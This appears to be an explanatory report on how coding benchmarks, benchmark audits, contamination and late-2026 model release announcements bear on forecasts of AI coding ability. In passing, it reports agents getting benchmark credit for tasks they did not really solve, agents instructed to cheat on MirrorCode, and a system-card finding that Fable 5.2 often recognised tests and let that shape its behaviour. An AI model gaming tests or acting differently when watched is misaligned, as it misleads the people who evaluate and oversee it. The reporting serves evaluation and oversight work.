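# Model Releases and Benchmarks as Evidence for Forecasts of AI Coding Ability

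## What is being forecast, and from what evidence?

Forecasts of AI coding ability estimate when AI systems will write, test and maintain software without human help. Forecasters rely mostly on public evidence: scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), companies' announcements of new models, and outside groups' measurements of commercial models. The date matters outside the software industry because AI companies do much of their research by writing and running code. An AI that took over programming could therefore also speed up the development of its successors.

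People draw very different conclusions from this evidence. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that sometime in 2027 an AI company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Eleven days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI abilities are far below what such forecasts project. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence.

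### Scores, work and dates

The easiest claim to check is that a new model scores higher on tests than the last one, since anyone with access to both can run the tests. Checking whether the model does more real software work requires evidence from workplaces about which jobs people hand over, how much of the result they keep, and how long they spend repairing it. A forecast that AI will automate software engineering by 2028, for example, is about what employers will choose to do as well as what the AI can do.

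The best-known measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR is the time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could finish in eight hours. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

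Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports the median answers from a 2023 survey of experts: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A newspaper headline could easily treat these as the same forecast, though they are 69 years apart. The survey is three years old and covered all work, not just programming.

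### Models, agents and releases

In this field, a model is a large neural network that a company has trained on text, code and other data, and that produces text in reply to text. It can write a program, but it needs a scaffold to open a file or run what it has written. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes (such as reading a file or running tests), and returns the results. This loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit on time or budget. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

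A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a scaffold for each new model before the main run. Such choices can matter a lot. In an account of a joint exercise in which several countries tested agents, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted that small changes in method had greatly altered the results of earlier exercises.

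A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Models do not keep this label for long. Sarma and colleagues count four companies that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and each briefly led the benchmarks.

A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it, through an app, through a paid connection for programmers, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers set by training) for download. One model can be released as more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. The same announcement describes work that Anthropic's engineers did with the models before release, including software migrations that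 would otherwise have been infeasible. The release date on a forecaster's chart therefore marks when a company chose to sell the model, and the ability existed inside the company somewhat earlier.

### Grading a coding task

Software suits automatic grading because one program can check another. Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, an example Anthropic uses. Testers give the agent a copy of the site's code and a short description of the problem. The agent reads through the files, edits some and stops. Grading software then tries to log in with an empty password and records a pass if the site refuses. It also checks that features that worked before still work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that draws on real problem reports from Python projects, likewise accepts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

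The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model passes in this way. Because agents vary from run to run, the rate depends on the rule for counting success. An agent that solves a task in 75% of attempts has a 42% chance of solving it three times in a row, and a 98% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. For coding, testers usually care most about success on the first try, and they repeat the runs to get a more stable estimate. METR makes six independent runs of each task.

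Automatic grading also limits a benchmark to work that a program can check, and progress on that work may not carry over to other work. METR's capability update of November 2026 included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

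Benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models. If two models score 94% and 95% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from chance alone, so the one-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language-model benchmarks. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, which under their formula means that the gap between the two scores was less than about 0.6 of its estimated standard error. The gap may be that small because models have mastered the task or because the test is too small to detect the remaining differences. Either way, forecasters have the same problem, because a trend in scores cannot continue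 past the top of the scale. METR (2026) reported early in the year that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated and that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks.

### From a test result to a date

A forecast gets from a single graded task to a calendar date by a chain of steps, and each step depends on a condition:

1. Task: a pass has to mean that the agent did the job described, and did not merely slip something past the tests.
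2. Pass rate: the benchmark's tasks have to resemble the work in question, and the model must not have met their solutions in training.
3. Comparison between models: each model has to have had a suitable scaffold, a sufficient budget and the same scoring rule.
4. Trend over release dates: the measure has to mean the same thing for old models as for new ones, and the chart has to include the best models of each period.
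5. Extrapolation: whatever has driven the growth has to go on driving it at the same pace, unless the forecaster can say how the pace will change.
6. Milestone: the level at which the forecaster stops the line has to be the level at which AI really could do the job.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than a table of scores suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own results for three models with those in HELM, an established public collection of benchmark results, and dropped four benchmarks because the two sets of results ranked the models differently. The models' outputs showed that scores on those four depended on whether a model followed the required answer format and had little to do with its ability. The trend in scores over release dates is more reliable in one respect, which takes some arithmetic to show.

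### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For its series of time horizons, which goes back to GPT-2, a model from 2019, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months. Suppose that today's best model has a time horizon of one hour and that this pace continues:

| Months from now | Time horizon | Height on a logarithmic scale |
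|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 21 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 28 | 16 hours | 4 |

On an ordinary chart, the early points would sit near the bottom and the last would be far above them. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and extrapolation means extending that line.

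A quantity that is now H and doubles every d months will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months, and it will reach a target T after d × log₂(T/H) months. Going from one hour to a working month of 160 hours takes about 7.3 doublings, which is 51 months at a doubling time of seven months and 29 months at a doubling time of four. An error in the starting point changes the forecast less. If the true horizon today is half an hour instead of one hour, the target will be reached one doubling time later.

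*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, offers forecasters some reassurance. It accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for METR's tasks. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slower pace. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

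The chart can't be used to determine how long a time horizon AI would need to automate a programmer's job. If the required horizon is 1,600 hours instead of 160, the same straight line reaches it 23 months later, assuming a seven-month doubling time.

### Who supplies the evidence

Developers know the most about their models because they can test them before release and watch their own staff work with them. They also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests on which strong models have little room left to improve. That is the obvious reason to omit them, but a company may also leave out a score because of cost, strategy or positioning, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

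Independent evaluators choose their own tests but see less than developers do. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. Its routine measurements cover public models, but not all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and in mid-2026 METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as lacking a time horizon.

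Companies occasionally let an evaluator examine internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues name this assessment as the biggest single influence on the forecast of a 2027 milestone, so the redactions make that forecast harder to check.

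Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers. Its *Making sense of AI* describes the group's independent evaluations of new models and its databases on computing power, chips and investment. Epoch AI also publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also discloses contracts with government agencies and with AI companies, including Google.

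Governments also test models, chiefly through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have examined some models before release by agreement with the developers, access that most independent groups get only by invitation. Only a selection of the two bodies' findings becomes public.

Forecasters work largely from what these others publish. Among forecasters, the AI Futures Project attracts the most argument over its dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, leads the group. Its money comes mainly from one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have also brought money to METR. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and its staff now maintain an interactive model that turns assumptions about AI progress into dates. Few forecasts of this kind have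 come due yet, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so readers have to judge them mostly by their evidence and reasoning.

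## What do coding benchmarks test, and how far can their scores be trusted?

SWE-bench is a family of coding benchmarks that draw on real problem reports. For about two years, AI companies routinely included SWE-bench scores in their announcements. Scores on its two best-known versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, rose from a third or less to more than 80%. OpenAI had helped create Verified and had recommended Pro. In 2026 it audited both, found many faulty tasks, and withdrew its support for each in turn.

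### One task from start to finish

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. A user reported that one of its functions, kernS, crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", which it should have turned into a mathematical expression. The report included the input and Python's error message, which showed that the function had used a variable called kern before giving it a value. A developer fixed the function and added a test to catch the bug if it came back. On GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, such a report is called an issue and the proposed fix is called a pull request.

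SWE-bench turns this exchange into a benchmark task by restoring SymPy's code to its state just before the fix. The agent gets that code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix or the tests. It would typically search for kernS, run the example to reproduce the crash, find the line that uses kern too early, and edit the function so that the variable always has a value by that point. The lines it adds and removes form a patch.

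Grading software applies the patch and runs the tests, and nobody reads the code. The test for this bug calls kernS on the reported input and checks that the answer equals 2x/(x−1). The other tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. An agent that fails even one test gets no credit.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the kernS task as a good one because the test checks exactly what the user reported and any correct repair will pass. It contrasts that task with one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is going out of use, in the exact words that scikit-learn's developers settled on in a later discussion. An agent would fail if it made the setting work or wrote a sensible warning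 in its own words.

### Building Verified and Pro

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks from 12 Python projects. Its makers collected the tasks automatically, so many had the same kind of fault as the scikit-learn task. In 2024 OpenAI worked with them and with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three had a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of those screened. The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%.

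OpenAI published 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024. The developers estimated that 196 of them would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original set. Part of that increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but agents also did better on tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

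Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,865 tasks from private commercial code and from public projects with copyleft licenses. These licenses require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms, which might deter AI companies from training on the code. *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide from the coding-tool maker Verdent, lists 731 public tasks, 858 held back and 276 private. Most published scores come from the public tasks. These cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, while Verified covers only Python.

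Scores rose quickly on both:

| Benchmark | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About August 2025 | 74.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Start of an eight-month period | 23.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | End of that period, by July 2026 | 80.3% |

The first score is GPT-4o's, and the others were the highest at the time. Scores on Verified kept rising after February. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* lists company-reported scores of 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9% for successive Claude models.

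### The audit of Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI had run an older model, o3, 64 times on every task and selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the total) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported.

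They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, accepting only one way of writing a correct solution. One task, for example, asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The original developer happened to put part of his solution in a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. If an agent calls its function anything else, the tests crash before checking whether the diagrams are right.

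In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that are too weak accept bad solutions, so tasks with weak tests tend to look solved and were less likely to be examined. All 82 tasks had passed the review by three developers in 2024, which suggests that screening in general can miss faulty tasks.

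If correct solutions could pass those 82 tasks only by luck, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. A score of 93.9% means passing about 50 more tasks. Some models may have guessed the required names from naming conventions elsewhere in a project's code, and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible. The other explanation is that the models had seen the answers.

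### Contamination

Every task in Verified comes from public code, and the fix for each was online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included some of these tasks. In the 2026 audit, it reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that task required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added edit_only in about version 4.1, which supplied the requirement missing from the description.

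OpenAI then looked for memorized tasks more systematically by using GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to try different ways of getting the models to reproduce them. Another AI model rated how much each reply revealed, and a separate check guarded against GPT-5 having revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

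Remembering a fix does not guarantee a pass. In another Django task, the login code made a needless database query when there was no username. The developers fixed this with two lines that stop early if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 produced both lines from a fragment of the description, and OpenAI called this the exact fix. But the model placed the lines before the code that looks for a login name under another label, such as an email address, so logins would break on any site whose code supplies an email address instead of a username.

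OpenAI published examples of tasks that models remembered but no count for each model, so the effect can't be subtracted from the scores. Constant contamination would matter less to forecasters than growing contamination. If later models have seen more copies and discussions of the tasks, scores will rise faster than ability. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly depended on how much exposure a model had had to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. The research group Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed" in its summary of the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*.

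### The audits of Pro

Within a day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected to the recommendation. The same page describes an audit of all the tasks in Pro. The auditor judged 15–24% of them unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact names that the original developers had chosen. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

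In May 2026 the data company Datacurve measured how often Pro's tests accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt 30 randomly chosen Pro tasks three times each, then used an AI judge to decide which of the 900 solutions worked. Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones, though Datacurve itself gives the rates as 8% and 25%. The judge could also have made mistakes, and 30 tasks is a small sample even with repeated attempts.

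The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's second, larger audit to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the company had recommended Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and that these then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code and tests investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

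OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review included a close look at the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

This audit also found weak tests, which the audit of Verified was poorly suited to catching. Some of Pro's tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. In other tasks, the description left out something the tests required or pointed the model toward the wrong behavior.

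OpenAI and Datacurve both had a commercial interest in the results of their audits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 21.7 points on Pro, according to CodingFleet, and Datacurve published its audit while launching a rival benchmark. Still, their audits and the one on LessWrong reached similar findings using different methods. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, had also dropped Pro before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models getting credit for tasks they had not really solved. Agents sometimes get such credit on other benchmarks too.

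### What a score of 80% can mean

Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, that 30 of them are broken, and that a model scores 80%. How many of the 70 sound tasks did it solve? That depends on how it did on the broken ones:

| Broken tasks passed | Sound tasks passed | Success rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 100% |
| 20 of 30 | 60 of 70 | 86% |
| 30 of 30 | 50 of 70 | 71% |

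A score of 80% could come from a model that solves every sound task or from one that fails more than a quarter of them. The last row is most plausible if the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incorrect solutions. If the tests are too strict, passes on broken tasks should be rare. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so a score of 80% would need some explanation.

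The top score on Pro was 80.3%, which is higher than its broken tasks seem to allow. A model that solved every sound task, passed every task whose main fault is weak tests, and failed all the other broken ones would score 75.3% by the engineers' figures and 76.7% by those from the agent review. Datacurve's error rates lead to a similar ceiling: if Pro's tests reject 24% of correct solutions, a model that always wrote correct code would score 76%. Unless the reviewers were too severe, the best model passed between 25 and 40 tasks whose requirements were missing, misleading or arbitrary. It may have inferred the developers' habits from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the fixes.

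Despite these problems, part of the rise on Pro is real. The score rose 57 points in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 of those points. The other 27 must come from the sound tasks, so the score on those tasks alone rose by at least 39 percentage points. Contamination could explain some of that increase, but OpenAI found little of it on Pro.

Small differences between models are much less trustworthy. If one model scores 80% and another 77%, the whole gap could come from broken tasks. Verdent sensibly advises treating Pro's rankings as tiers. Broken tasks can also hide real differences. If 30% of the tasks are broken and no model can pass them, a 10-point gap on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 points in the published scores.

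### What saturation does to a forecast

When a benchmark is nearly saturated, its trend line can understate or overstate progress. Verified scores rose only six points in the six months before February 2026, but much of that apparent slowdown came from the test. If the 82 faulty tasks were out of reach, a model scoring 80.9% had already solved 97% of the rest and had almost nothing left to gain. If instead 31 of its passes were on faulty tasks, the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it had solved about 89% of the others. The later climb to 93.9% could overstate progress, because many of the extra passes must have come from tasks that OpenAI considered faulty.

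The top score on Pro rose by about seven points a month, and at that pace it would reach 100% within three months of hitting 80.3%. Extrapolating the trend therefore predicts only when models will reach the benchmark's maximum score, which may not be close to when AI can do a programmer's job.

The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret, because a score shows how many tasks a model can do but gives little information about how much harder the next ones are. Scores on Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in about 18 months, while scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight. Progress may have sped up, or Pro's tasks may be closer together in difficulty. If all the tasks in a benchmark were equally hard, a small improvement in the models could take the score from near zero to near 100%. The same improvement would barely move the score on a benchmark whose tasks ranged from trivial to nearly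 impossible.

Moving to a harder benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but a forecaster can't combine the new scores with the old ones into a single trend. In June 2026 the leading model scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a new benchmark called FrontierCode, weeks before OpenAI gave 80.3% as the top score on Pro. The two scores reflect different tasks and standards.

### Newer benchmarks

The makers of newer benchmarks have tried to fix these faults, though their fixes usually have drawbacks. The most direct remedy for contamination is to write new tasks, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE, the benchmark it launched alongside its audit of Pro. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects, and the solutions never became part of those projects. The tests check what a program does, not how the agent wrote it, and agents have no internet access. The reference solutions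 average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for Pro.

VentureBeat reports that, in the same comparison that found Pro's errors, DeepSWE's tests accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. Datacurve was evaluating its own benchmark in that comparison. An unsigned review, *Auditing DeepSWE*, reports a reference solution that fails its own test, which suggests that newly written tasks can be broken too. DeepSWE still distinguishes between strong models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, lists it as unsaturated.

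Keeping tasks secret protects a benchmark for longer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 developers, each set in a project that its author helps maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours per task. They looked for weak tests by trying to pass them with deliberately bad solutions, and for overly strict tests by writing unusual but correct solutions and checking that these passed. For some complex tasks, an AI model adjusts the tests to fit the names an agent has chosen, so that a harmless difference in naming doesn't cause failure.

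Lu and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the tasks are secret. People found the flaws in Pro partly because anyone could read its public tasks.

FrontierCode is also stricter than SWE-bench. An agent's code must meet the maintainers' written criteria, including rules on style and on how much of the project it may change. In one task, models have to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same message, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could split the warning in two. Low scores on FrontierCode are therefore partly due to working code that doesn't meet a project's standards.

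Other benchmarks use much larger tasks, to postpone saturation and to measure work that takes people weeks. One is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in full in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the original program on any input to see the output. The 25 programs include small Unix tools, programming language interpreters and biology software.

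A rebuilt program counts only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, because an agent that knew them all could store the right answers in a table. Epoch AI also tested the safeguards by telling agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

In the best-known result, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is a judgment, since nobody timed an engineer on the task. The best version of the rebuilt program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one for an obscure date-editing command. Epoch AI considers this nearly perfect, but it counts as a failure under Epoch AI's own scoring rule. Scores can therefore understate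 ability when the rule is this strict, as well as overstate it when the tests are weak.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the first results with 56% and that no model solved the most complex tasks. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), Epoch AI and METR estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Comparing models on the same tasks gives better evidence of progress than comparing scores from different benchmarks.

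Most of the original programs in MirrorCode are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember. Memorization may therefore have helped, but it can't explain all the results. The tasks are also specified more completely than new software usually is, because the agent can run the original program to settle any question about what its copy should do.

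### Scores in late 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic was comparing its models with rival models on two of the newer benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the second as 34 technical projects, such as rewriting the program git in another language or training a weather-forecasting model, with up to 20 hours for each. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the scores for both. The figures for CursorBench, another coding benchmark, come from Anthropic's September announcement, as reported by the software company Vellum.

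| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (November) | Fable 5.2: 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (November) | Fable 5.2: 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 65.5% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 61.2% |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 (September) | Fable 5.1: 73.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 67.2% | not given |

FrontierSWE and FrontierCode percentages measure different things. FrontierSWE gives partial credit, so 69.9% is the average score per project, not the share of projects finished. It has only 34 projects, so going from zero to full marks on one raises the average by almost three points. FrontierCode gives zero to any solution that breaks one of the maintainers' essential rules and grades the rest on quality. Its scores also depend on how much computing effort each model could use, and in November Gemini 4 Carbon ran at a lower setting than Fable 5.2.

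FrontierCode scores are already hard to compare over time because the benchmark has changed. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 five months later. Version 1.1 was released between those two results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online. Measuring progress over those months requires scores for both models on the same version.

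A forecaster also cannot assume that the strongest model overall is the strongest programmer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper rated it as bad at software engineering.

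## What does a release announcement show, and what does it leave out?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with an announcement, a product page and a system card, which reports the company's tests of the model's capability and safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Forecasters usually get their first scores for a new model from documents like these. The scores come from real tests, but the company decides which tests to show, how to run them and which rival models to include.

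### Anthropic's coding results

The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of 14 benchmarks, two of which Anthropic classes as coding by agents. The table compares Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's and Google's best models at the time, and also with two Claude models from September:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
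| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |

Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points higher on FrontierCode than Fable 5.1, the model it replaced. Most of that gain had already come with Opus 5.5, a cheaper model released between the two, so Fable 5.2 raised Anthropic's best score by 3.6 points.

Both Fable models ran FrontierCode at the Xhigh effort setting. Effort controls how much reasoning and checking a model does on a task. Anthropic used each model's highest available effort except where noted in its table, and the highest for Fable 5.2 is Max. Franzen found a likely reason for choosing Xhigh instead: the system card shows that Fable 5.2 scored lower at Max. Choosing the best of several settings tends to raise a published score slightly, because some of the difference between settings is luck.

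Anthropic also made claims about coding without giving scores. It reported that Fable 5.2 could run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents (copies of a model working on parts of a job). The product page doesn't give the share of such projects that succeeded. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that projects his team had worked on for weeks with other models were finished and approved within days with Fable 5.2. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so his experience may be unusual.

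### What outsiders added in two weeks

Much of the early commentary reinterpreted Anthropic's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, saw minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large gains on others. He was most impressed by the Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects. He kept Opus 5.5 as his default for most work and noted that it stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge compares finished pieces of work. On one of them, AA-Briefcase, the lead was only 15 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 52% of the comparisons.

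cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found a gap in the system card. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behavior. In 43% of the audits, it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence what it did, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. The audits did not measure coding skill, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a coding score. It is still a reason to doubt that an agent will treat a customer's code exactly as it treats a benchmark task.

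New measurements took longer. METR's update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, appeared on November 20, eleven days after the release.

### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. In September, OpenAI called the previous Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The new records it announced in November were mainly in professional, scientific and legal work, while for coding it emphasized efficiency and cleaner code.

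FrontierCode 2.0 is the only coding benchmark that appears in both launches. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. That helps customers choose between OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how either compares with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with the older GPT-6 Astra, which scored 6.3 points lower and which OpenAI had replaced within eight days. The new Astra may not have closed the gap, since Kan and colleagues rated it poorly for software engineering.

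OpenAI compared the new Astra directly with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same basic prices. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Astra's as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. So if the cost figures reflect these prices, Fable 5.2 must have used far more tokens, perhaps 20 times as many, which a ranking by score alone would not show.

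OpenAI also pointed out that Fable 5.2's result excluded nine tasks on which a weaker model had taken over. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered Fable 5.2's score.

### How much the choice of benchmark matters

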